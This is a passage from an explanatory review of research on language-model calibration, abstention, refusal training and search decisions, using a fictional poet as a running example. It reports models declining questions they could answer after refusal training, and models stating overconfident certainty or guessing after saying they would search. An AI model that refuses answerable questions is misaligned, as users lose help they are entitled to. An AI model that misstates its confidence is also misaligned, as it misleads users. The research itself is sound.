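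If the attempt ends with "Confidence: 0.85", the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities for that number. The teacher is given the answer, so it favours a number close to 1. The student learns to output the same confidence, even though it won't have the answer when a user asks a question.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the student cannot work out the teacher's chance of success from the question alone if the extra information affects that chance. The student's best estimate is its own chance of success. Since developers choose information that helps, the teacher succeeds more often than the student, so copying the teacher's confidence makes the student overconfident.

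One paper tested two forms of distillation on Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, using science questions and tasks that require software tools. Average stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons. Qwen's rose from 97.1% to 99.6% on the tool tasks with one form of distillation. The paper concludes that distillation made overconfidence worse, but in its figures the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in all eight cases, because accuracy rose more than confidence did. On science questions, Qwen's gap fell from 58.7 points to 48.1 with one form and 12.9 with the other.

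Distillation can still make confidence less useful for ranking answers. On the tool tasks, the chance that one of Qwen's right answers had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%. This measure counts ties as failures, and ties are common when nearly every answer has a confidence close to 100%. But the same form of distillation improved Olmo's ranking on those tasks, from 35% to 50%.

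### Reasoning training and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one question, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog, based on a dose per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. Other questions contain false assumptions, have no known answer or concern events after a model's training. A model passes by declining to answer, expressing doubt or pointing out what is missing. A smaller language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

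The researchers compared two reasoning models with the assistants they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training usually helps. Giving one of the models more time to think raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

Tülu 3, an open model with published versions from each stage of post-training, helps show where the change occurs. Abstention mostly improved during training on example answers and then on human preferences, but it fell in the last stage, which used rewards for answers that a program could verify. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading, since rewarding only correct answers gives a model no incentive to abstain. On questions with missing context, however, abstention had already dropped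 sharply in the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples included few such questions.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in six newer pairs of open models. The ordinary assistants were better at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at solving answerable ones, while the reverse was true of the reasoning versions.

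The reasoning models often identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning but then kept going, sometimes by estimating the missing number. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't.

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore designed a reward that favours stopping once the model has identified a gap:

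reward = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

Here a is 1 for a right answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that notices the gap in the tenth sentence and correctly abstains after 40 gets 0.63. If it stops after 12, it gets 0.92.

In four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, this raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 17.5 percentage points according to the main text, or 14.7% according to the abstract. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, compared with 9 points for a reward that simply penalised length. Rewarding only right answers and correct abstentions also increased abstention, and accuracy fell by 2 points. This is some evidence that models abstain more when they can earn credit for it. However, the training and test questions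 came from the same collections, and the instructions included a warning that information might be missing.

Nobody could answer most of these questions, so better results on them don't show that a model would notice it has never learned Ferrisby's birthday.

### Building refusals from a model's own errors

Different models get different questions wrong, so the examples that teach a model to say "I don't know" have to be based on that model's own answers. Researchers start with questions whose answers they know and ask the model each one, preferably several times. If the model usually gets a question right, they keep its answer as a training example. If it usually gets the question wrong, they use "I don't know" as the target answer instead. They then fine-tune the model on both kinds of example.

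Training a model on the right answers it is missing can eventually make it hallucinate more. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. One possible reason is that such examples teach a model to answer when it has no stored fact to draw on.

Refusal training also makes models decline some questions they would have answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong. After training, it declines 45 of the 60 it got wrong, but also 10 of the 40 it got right.

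| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| After refusal training | 30 | 15 | 55 | 33% |

The model's answers are now much more reliable, but users no longer get a quarter of the right ones. How many they lose depends on how well the model's internal activity separates right answers from wrong ones. The separation is poor when a wrong answer is strongly associated with the subject.

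The labels can also be wrong. If researchers test a model with its thinking turned off, they may label a fact as unknown when the model could have recalled it by thinking first. Training on that label would teach the model to refuse a question it could have answered.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a model's stated confidence as well as its answer. RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, is a 2025 method that adds a Brier penalty to the usual reward for a right answer. If q is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

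reward = y − (q − y)².

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating the true probability gives the best average score. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty, and the model has a 30% chance of being right. Its average reward is 0.09 if it states 30%, 0 if it states 0%, and −0.27 if it states 90%. Without the penalty, the average would be 0.30 in all three cases, so training would not favour the accurate figure. The reward with the penalty still favours better answers, because a model that states its true chance p of being right receives p² on average.

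Zhang and colleagues tested RLCR against GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. They also tested their own remedy, CaOPD, which changes distillation only in what the student learns about confidence. The model attempts a question several times, typically eight, and a program checks the answers. If three of eight are right, the student learns to state a confidence of 0.375 instead of the teacher's near-certainty, but it still learns how to answer from the teacher.

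| Model and task | GRPO accuracy | RLCR accuracy | CaOPD accuracy | GRPO ECE | RLCR ECE | CaOPD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 74.5% | 65.8% | 80.3% | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 65.7% | 61.9% | 70.9% | 0.304 | 0.175 | 0.133 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 59.7% | 53.4% | 64.0% | 0.353 | 0.229 | 0.241 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 68.4% | 60.6% | 67.6% | 0.286 | 0.214 | 0.180 |

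RLCR improved calibration in all four cases, but accuracy was 4 to 9 points lower than with GRPO. It also did little to make confidence higher for right answers than for wrong ones. CaOPD did better on most measures, and its accuracy was close to or above that of the same distillation without the confidence change. These results come from the team that developed CaOPD, so they are weaker evidence about how well RLCR can work.

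CaOPD's benefit only partly carried over to a new subject. After CaOPD training on tool tasks, Qwen3-8B's confidence on chemistry questions was still far from accurate, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.358, though this was a clear improvement on the 0.599 after ordinary distillation.

### Rewarding a model for judging its own reports

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to match their stated confidence to how consistently they answer. Their method, RLMF, uses the following steps:

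1. The model writes several responses to a question and states a confidence for each sentence.
2. The researchers estimate the model's actual consistency for each sentence by comparing it with other sampled responses.
3. They calculate F, the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close to that consistency.
4. The model predicts F for its own response. If its prediction is P, its self-judgement scores Z = 1 − (P − F)².
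5. For responses that match confidence to consistency better than average, the researchers multiply that part of the training signal by 1 + Z.

Suppose three of four stated confidences match, so F is 0.75. If the model predicts 0.95, Z is 0.96 and the multiplier is 1.96. If it predicts 0.25, Z is 0.75 and the multiplier is 1.75. Both multipliers give the response more weight in training, but the response with the better self-judgement gets slightly more. Separate rewards encourage right answers and confidence that matches accuracy.

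Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets, including mathematics. They used a scale from 0 to 1 to score how well stated confidence matched consistency.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RLMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

The paper's headline gain of 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning is for Qwen, while the gain for Llama was 9%. Qwen scored at least 0.82 on every dataset, so the skill transferred well beyond the training questions. Accuracy rose from 55% to 57% for Qwen and from 31% to 41% for Llama, although ordinary reinforcement learning produced almost the same gain for Llama.

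The choice of training questions mattered a great deal. Liu and colleagues selected questions where the model had rated its own confidence reports as very good or very poor. When they chose at random instead, Qwen's accuracy fell to 23%.

This method mainly matches confidence to consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong birthday for Ferrisby every time would score well by stating high confidence. For Llama, ordinary reinforcement learning produced a better Brier score than RLMF, 0.20 compared with 0.26.

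### What refusals cost, and what laboratories disclose

RLCR, CaOPD and RLMF train models to report confidence, so someone still has to decide when a model should decline to answer. Even perfect calibration doesn't prevent unnecessary refusals. The calibrated model in the earlier example gave five answers 80% confidence and five 40%. If it declined below 50%, it would avoid three of its four errors but also withhold two of its six right answers.

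The main results for these methods don't report how often models needlessly decline to answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues found only a small loss of accuracy on answerable questions, but that does not show how many of those questions their models declined unnecessarily. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models seldom abstained when they should have answered, though they did not test whether each model had the facts it needed.

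The lower hallucination rates of 2026 do not show how laboratories achieved them. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% rate, for example, could come from refusal examples, a penalty for wrong answers or a stricter threshold for answering. Kalai and two of his three co-authors worked at OpenAI, but their paper proposes changes to public tests and does not describe how the company trains its models. OpenAI's 2023 comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training is more informative because it shows how that training changed the model's calibration.

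## Deciding when to look something up

A search tool can supply a birthday that a model never learned, but only if the model uses it. In many assistants search is optional, and the obvious trigger for it is the model's own estimate of whether it knows the answer. If that estimate is too high, the model doesn't search. A model that confidently gives 14 June as Maud Ferrisby's birthday has no reason to look up the date. On this argument, search still depends on the model's ability to recognize what it does not know.

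The argument fails if developers require the model to search, and it weakens if something else triggers the search, such as the word "latest" in a question. It also leaves out the resources a search uses and how much it helps. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats recognising uncertainty, deciding to retrieve and estimating whether the benefit of retrieval justifies the resources it uses as separate abilities.

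### When a search is worth its cost

A search is worth making when

(q − p) × V > C,

where p is the model's chance of being right from memory, q is its chance after searching, V is the value of a right answer, and C is the cost of the search in money and time.

Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer and loses 0.1 points if it searches. It would be right 95% of the time after searching and 40% of the time from memory, but it estimates its accuracy from memory at 90%.

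| | Accuracy from memory | Gain from searching | Gain minus cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Search |
| Model's estimate | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.05 | Answer from memory |

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, and searching yields 0.85 points on average after a small penalty for the search. If a model estimates its accuracy without searching at 0.9 but its true accuracy is 0.4, it skips the search and loses 0.45 points on average. If its true accuracy is 0.9 and it estimates 0.4, it searches needlessly but loses only 0.05. Researchers call the first mistake under-searching and the second over-searching. When the penalty for searching is small, under-searching does more damage.

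An overconfident model may still search. In this example, the model skips a worthwhile search only if the penalty for searching is between 0.05 and 0.55. If the penalty were 0.02, it would search.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses a similar rule, in which searching multiplies the reward by a discount γ, so the model should search when γq is at least p. A model's stated confidence on PopQA questions had an expected calibration error of 0.618. Ding and colleagues reduced this to 0.029 by fitting a curve to the model's results on other questions. They gave the model the corrected confidence before it decided whether to search. But if a well-calibrated correction gave every question the same confidence, the model would have to search on all of them or none.

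Even a model that knew p exactly could not decide from p alone, because q also varies. A question may be hard both with and without a search. *SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) measured the gain from searching by having a DeepSeek model answer the same questions several times with and without search. When asked for the birthplace of the poet Leonard Nathan, the model was right in one of four attempts from memory and in all four with search. Across 1,632 questions, most of which required combining several facts, the gain had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

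Ning and colleagues then tested whether forecasts made in advance could predict these gains. The original forecasts had a Brier score of 0.237, worse than the 0.215 from always forecasting the average. Correcting them with past results improved the score to 0.180. The corrected forecasts beat the average almost entirely by predicting which questions were hard. They explained less than 2% of the variation in how much a search helped, and training similar predictors on up to 1,100 questions made little difference.

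### What sets off a search

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models search when they need to. They asked four small open models 817 questions from TruthfulQA, ten times each, without tools. If a model got a question wrong at least once, they counted that question as needing a search for that model. They then offered each model a search tool. The table gives search rates calculated from their counts.

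| Model | Searched when it needed to | Searched when it did not need to |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26% | 17% |

All four models searched more often when they needed help than when they didn't, but they failed to search on most of the questions where they needed it. A model that never searched would have made fewer wrong decisions than any of them, if missed and needless searches count equally. However, Cheng and colleagues did not check whether searching would have corrected the errors, and web pages may repeat the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for.

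The models' internal activity indicated when they needed to search more accurately than their decisions did. Cheng and colleagues trained a probe on this activity to predict whether a model needed to search. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, most wrong decisions occurred on questions where the probe's prediction was correct. When they used the probe to force or block searches on new TruthfulQA questions, wrong decisions fell from 30% to 20% for Qwen3-8B and from 29% to 16% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model can therefore have usable internal information that it needs to search and still not search, which counts against the idea that its self-knowledge alone triggers the search.

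The wording of a question can also prompt a model to look something up. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial products on 400 multiple-choice questions, each with the option "not enough information". Half the questions were about details in news stories from 17 and 18 November 2025, which the researchers believed to be later than the models' training data. One asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. The other half were about widely known facts, such as which international agreement regulates trade in conventional arms.

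The last two columns divide the news questions by whether they contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent".

| Product | Searched on familiar questions | Searched on news questions | News questions with a time cue | News questions without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 34% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 64% | 62% | 66% |

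Mistral Small chose the right answer in 38 of the 39 cases where it searched. It did not search on 152 news questions, and on 90 of those it chose "not enough information", although a search could have supplied the information. This may be another case of a model failing to act on a sign that it lacks a fact, or the model may simply abstain often.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored products on news questions from −1 to 1. A product gains a point for searching and answering correctly, and generally loses one for not searching. Its score is its total points divided by the number of questions. GPT-5 mini scored 0.83 on questions with a time cue and 0.58 on those without one. Grok 4 Fast scored 0.85 with a cue and 0.57 without.

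Time cues appeared in 58% of the news questions and in only one of the 200 familiar ones. A program that searched whenever a question contained one would therefore look fairly selective on this test, even with no information about what the model had learned. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did search on most news questions without a time cue, but exact prices and unfamiliar names may have prompted those searches. A question about Ferrisby's birthday has no such cue.

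The study has serious flaws, most of which its authors report:

- GPT-5 mini never received the instruction that told the other products to search only for current information or obscure facts. Grok 4 Fast did receive it, along with a stray sentence about invoices, and still searched on 90% of news questions, so the instruction alone does not explain Mistral's low rate.
- The software recorded a search for every Gemini 2.5 Flash response, so that product's search decisions are unknown.
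- Claude 3.5 Haiku often abstained after searching, probably because the software cut off or lost its answer.
- Some answer keys were wrong, and some questions referred to an article without naming it.
- Products that answered news questions without search were right 69% to 79% of the time, against 25% for guessing, so many of the answers were easy to infer.

Each product also answered each question only once in each condition. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer products may search differently.

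### The case for always searching

If models are bad at deciding when to search, developers could make them search every time. This works well for direct factual questions. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen2.5 3B and tested them on seven sets of questions. A version that searched almost every time got 38.1% right on average, more than any version that chose when to search. A version that could not search got 23.1%.

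The main objection to searching is cost. On one set of 400 questions, Ning and colleagues found that allowing searches raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.6%, but also raised the average number of tokens per question from 1,069 to 6,829. Suppose tokens cost $1 per million and each extra right answer is worth $0.20. The extra tokens then cost as much as 2.9 points of accuracy are worth, so the 4.2-point gain makes searching slightly better than never searching. If tokens cost twice as much, never searching is better. At the original price, a selector that had already seen sample results for each question could do about 2.5 points better than the best fixed policy, but a model deciding in advance doesn't have those results.

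Search can also make models less likely to abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as how many eggs tigers lay. With search, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, and without it the drop is about 2.5 points.

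One reason for the drop is that published text mostly records what people know. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Six models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the retrieved documents indicated this, but 16% to 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer.

Search results can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found that when four frontier models received misleading results on questions they had answered correctly without tools, they gave wrong answers 33% to 40% of the time.

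A model that must search first also has to decide whether to search again. When o4-mini was allowed more searches, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven, but its costs kept rising. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) reports the opposite problem, with models that barely searched more when sources disagreed, even though they had plenty of searches left. Always searching is therefore a good answer to the argument when a user asks one direct question and searches are cheap, but it doesn't remove every decision that depends on what the model knows.

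### Rules and training for selective search

The first methods for deciding when to search, from 2022 to 2024, mostly used simple rules. A popularity rule triggers a search when the subject is obscure, for example when its Wikipedia page gets few visits. Models fail more often on rare facts, but this rule can miss obscure facts about famous people, such as a little-known birthday, and it doesn't account for differences in what each model knows.

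An uncertainty rule instead bases the decision on the model's own probabilities. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes early versions in which the model drafts an answer and calls a tool only if its uncertainty is high. This saves searches but misses errors the model makes confidently. Later methods train the model to make the decision itself. *SMART* (2025), for example, used training examples intended to reduce "tool overuse".

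That problem persists. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models called a tool about 20% of the time when none of the available tools was relevant.

Penalising searches can make a model search too little. Lin and colleagues trained a Qwen model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus 0.05 for each search. The model often answered from memory when it did not know the answer, and its average accuracy was 33.2%, about 5 points below the version that almost always searched.

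Their own method, AdaSearch, trains the decision separately:

1. The model learns to answer questions both from memory and with search.
2. It then answers each training question several times from memory. If at least half the answers are right, the researchers label the question as one it can answer without searching.
3. The model learns to reason about whether it can answer a question and to predict this label.

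In use, the model first decides whether to search, then either answers from memory or starts searching. AdaSearch made 34% to 38% fewer searches than the version that almost always searched. Accuracy fell from 38.1% to 36.0% for Qwen and from 40.7% to 39.0% for Llama 3.2 3B.

The decisions were still poor. When the Qwen model chose to answer from memory, it was right only 45% of the time, averaged over the seven sets, and Llama was right 53% of the time. The grading required an exact match, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong because they were worded differently. Qwen's 45% is about twice the accuracy of the version that answered everything from memory, so its choices were better than random. But AdaSearch probably skipped many searches it needed.

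Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, compare what a model does with what it reports about its knowledge. At each step of training, they ask the model in a separate run whether it can answer confidently, and calculate

b = P(Yes) − P(No).

The model's action is consistent with its report if it answers when b is positive or searches when b is negative. The reward is then

reward = A × (1 + 0.1S),

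where A is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and S is the share of steps with a consistent action. A right answer with three consistent steps out of four earns 1.075. A wrong answer earns nothing, so the model gains nothing by being consistently overconfident and wrong.

MetaRAG's average accuracy was 41.7% with Qwen2.5 3B and 45.4% with the 7B version, compared with 39.8% and 43.9% for the best competing method. It also searched more often than that method. With the 3B model, it made 1.60 searches per question, compared with 1.32. The reward for consistency mainly reduced the number of searches and doesn't explain the gain in accuracy. Without the reward, the 3B model scored 41.9% but made 2.14 searches per question.

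Qi and colleagues also tested whether the 7-billion-parameter model's uncertainty could separate questions it could answer from those it couldn't. The original model's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.595. MetaRAG raised this slightly, to 0.602, while the three other search-training methods lowered it. Training a model to search well can therefore make its uncertainty a less reliable guide to when it should search.

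A language model's choice not to search can be a sign that it is more likely to answer correctly. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026) let Llama 3.1 8B search a collection of mathematical texts while it solved problems. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the model solved 63.7% of those for which it chose not to search, compared with 44.2% of the whole set when it had no search tool.

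The two figures cover different problems, because the model searched on 14% of the easiest ones and 60% of the hardest. Adjusting for the five difficulty levels raises the figure without a tool to only about 48%, but problems also vary within each level. The model got about 30% right when it searched, so its choice was a useful sign of whether it would succeed. The searches themselves added little. After searching, the model correctly answered 25 problems it had got wrong without the tool, but missed 25 it had got right.

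This evidence comes from one small model tested on mathematics, where a problem's difficulty often shows in its wording. It does not show that a model's choice to answer from memory would be as informative when the question is about a poet's birthday.

### Facts that no question asks for

Most of these methods start with a question, but people also ask models to write reports, plan trips and solve problems in several steps. Suppose a user asks for a short introduction to Ferrisby's poems, and the model writes that she published her first book at 24. That statement depends on her date of birth, but the user never asked for it, so no question prompts the model to check it. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) separates tasks that mix remembered and looked-up information from those that need only one or the other.

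Small risks add up in a long text. If an introduction contains 30 facts and each independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. But a search can raise the accuracy of any one fact by at most 2 percentage points. If a correct fact has a value of 1 and a search must gain more than 0.1 to be justified, no single fact is worth checking under the decision rule. Checking makes sense only if an error does much more harm than this assumes, or if one search can verify many facts.

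AdaSearch chooses whether to search before it starts answering, so if it chooses to answer from memory, it cannot search later to catch such errors. Methods that let a model search while reasoning can help, but the model must first recognise that it is relying on an uncertain fact. In one of Shakya and colleagues' examples, a model had to factor x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4 as far as possible using whole-number coefficients. Without search, it assumed that x⁴ + 4 could not be factored and got the final answer wrong. When it could search, it questioned this assumption, looked up the factorisation and got the right answer.

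A model can also recognise that it needs to search and still not do so. In an example from *Search, Do not Guess* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B wrote that it needed to search for the director of the film *The Great Silence*, then named Sergio Leone from memory without searching. The director was Sergio Corbucci. The paper's remedy is to train small models to search every time.

FLARE, an uncertainty method from 2023, drafts the next sentence and searches if any token in it has a low probability, so the model does not have to write a question first. It could therefore catch a low-probability guess at Ferrisby's age in the middle of a paragraph, but it would miss a wrong age that the model gives with high probability.

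## Why looked-up text does not replace what the model remembers

A model that searches for Maud Ferrisby's birthday still has to word the query, pick out the right page, judge whether that page gives her birthday, and decide what to do if the page contradicts the date it remembers. What the model remembers can help at each step. For example, a model that knows roughly when Ferrisby lived can rule out a page about a modern namesake.

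### Finding the page and reading it

Many search systems use a dense retriever, a model that turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and returns the passages closest to the query. The retriever also has knowledge stored in its parameters. According to *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026), retrievers tend to favour passages containing answers they already encode. For a query such as "what is the most popular programming language?", a passage with a well-known answer may rank above one with a newer answer. The bias can help when the encoded answer is right, but search is least needed for those questions.

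Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested what happens after a model sends a search query. They gave two open models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 Nano, questions that the models had answered wrongly from memory and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents to search. The table compares two kinds of help against ordinary searching.

| Help given | Change in Qwen3.5's accuracy | Change in Nemotron's accuracy |
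|---|---|---|
| A page with the answer at the top of the first results | +22 points | +10 points |
| The decisive passage placed directly in the prompt | +57 points | +26 points |

The models opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of attempts when the page was at the top of the results. In 19 of 51 attempts with the passage already in its prompt, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and gave no answer. These tests used only 25 or 26 questions per model, and Nemotron's 10-point gain could be due to chance.

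In a larger set of runs, Pagadala and colleagues put a wrong guess into the conversation, usually one the model had made from memory. The guess did not noticeably misdirect the searches, since the pages retrieved with and without it differed about as much as the pages from two runs with no guess. But Nemotron's final answer matched the wrong guess 21% of the time, compared with 3% without it. A correct guess raised Nemotron's accuracy from 13% to 34% and Qwen's from 29% to 46%, perhaps because checking a candidate answer is easier than finding one.

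### When the text does not contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Google, defines a text as sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible, definite answer to the question. In one example, the question is which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, whether or not the story is true, while one that only explains what a 404 error means is relevant but insufficient.

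The researchers labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and texts by hand. The table shows how models responded to them.

| Model | Sufficient text: right | Wrong | Declined | Insufficient text: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
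| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

On larger public datasets, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions for which the looked-up text was insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses. In other cases, the model remembered the answer or supplied a missing link between facts in the text. A model that declined whenever the text was insufficient would give none of these correct answers.

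Joren and colleagues trained a simple predictor of errors that combines the model's confidence in its answer with a label for whether the looked-up text contains enough information to answer the question. When Gemini, GPT and Gemma models declined to answer wherever the predictor predicted an error, the share of their given answers that were correct rose by 2% to 10%. On some datasets, the predictor did no better than confidence alone.

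The same study reports that adding text made models decline less often. Claude's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2% and Gemini's from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is desirable, because the text often supplied the answer. Gemini's 100% was also measured on questions whose answers change over time, which a model without current information has good reason to decline.

In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report from the same research that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no text and 66.1% wrongly when given insufficient text. The first figure covers all the questions, but the second covers only those for which the retrieved text was insufficient. Those questions are probably harder, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of adding text.

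*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses 700 questions that a March 2025 copy of a wiki about the video game *Minecraft* could answer, and 300 about features that the wiki documented only later. One of the 300 asks how much protection copper horse armour gives. The March 2025 copy lists leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, so a search finds related text but not the answer.

The 27 models, some tested both with and without thinking, correctly abstained on an average of 17.1% of these 300 questions without retrieval and 56.4% after one round of retrieval. When models could request up to two more rounds, the rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. A model that retrieves more text may find a passage about something similar and answer from that. Thakur and colleagues do not count a reply as abstention if it denies that the new item exists, because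 a model with old information cannot know whether it exists.

Retrieval can therefore make models more likely to decline to answer when they don't know, which qualifies the finding of Joren and colleagues. The effect depends on what the retrieved page contains. *CLADE* (2026) compared pages that did not mention the answer with pages that gave only its broader category, such as a type of disease instead of the specific disease. Qwen2.5-7B declined 83.8% of the time with the first kind of page and 55.3% with the second. Without any text, models also guessed wrong more often on the questions paired with category-only pages, so those questions may have been harder to begin with. But averaged over three models, both kinds of page led to more abstention than no page, by 28.5 points for the first kind and 14.7 points for the second.

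### Right or wrong memory against right or wrong text

A sufficient page can still be wrong. Ferrisby was born on 9 March, so there are four cases.

| | The page gives 9 March | The page gives 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| **The model remembers 9 March** | Either source gives the right answer | The model should keep its own date |
| **The model remembers 14 June** | The model should use the page's date | The model should decline or search again |

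The model can only compare the date on the page with the one it remembers. A mismatch alone doesn't show which date is wrong, and both can be wrong even when they match, because the same error may be in the page and the model's training text.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) created these conflicts with 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. They asked six models each question without a document, then with a document containing either the right answer or an altered one. When its memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and kept its answer 33% of the time. Claude Opus followed the document 31% of the time and kept its answer 59% of the time. When only the document was right, both models followed it 90% of the time.

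We can use these results to estimate how fixed rules would perform. GPT-4o was right 46.7% of the time from memory and 94.1% of the time with a correct document. With a wrong document, it can be right only if it remembers the correct answer (46.7%) and keeps that answer despite the document (32.7%), which happens about 15% of the time. For the table, we assume that memory is equally reliable whether or not the document is right, and that a model told to trust the text reads it perfectly.

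| Share of documents that are right | Always trust the text | Always trust memory | GPT-4o, estimated | Always choose a right source if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 47% | 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 47% | 55% | 73% |
| 10% | 10% | 47% | 23% | 52% |

Trusting the text works much better than trusting memory when documents are reliable, but much worse when most of them are wrong. The best rule also depends on the question. If a model's memory of a famous date is right 99% of the time, trusting memory is better even when 95% of documents are right. To reach the accuracy in the last column, a model would have to choose the right source for every question, which requires knowing how reliable its own memory is on that question.

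*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) shows the same reversal with methods designed to handle conflicts between a document and the model's memory. On ClashEval, it scored each method by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, a method that increases the document's influence scored 78.9 on correct documents and −67.0 on altered ones. A method that doesn't use the document scored about −9 on both, and had the better overall score because 89% of the documents in this test were wrong. The paper's own method beat the others that use the document when most documents were wrong, but scored lower than ordinary use of the document when at least half were right.

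### How confidence affects which source wins

In ClashEval, the more probability a model assigned to its own answer, the less often it used the document's answer instead. Each increase of 10 percentage points in that probability reduced use of the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the type of question. The models also resisted implausible values. Asked for the maximum daily dose of a drug, GPT-4o gave 20 mg from memory, when the right answer was 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave 30 mg and one that wrongly gave 45 mg, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Even an inaccurate memory can therefore help a model reject some bad errors.

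Wu and colleagues used this confidence to choose between sources. They ranked each answer from memory by its probability among the model's other answers from memory, and ranked each answer based on a document among its other document-based answers. For each question, they kept whichever answer ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy on conflicts rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, counting both kinds of conflict equally. The share of conflicts in which it wrongly followed the document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but the share in which it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

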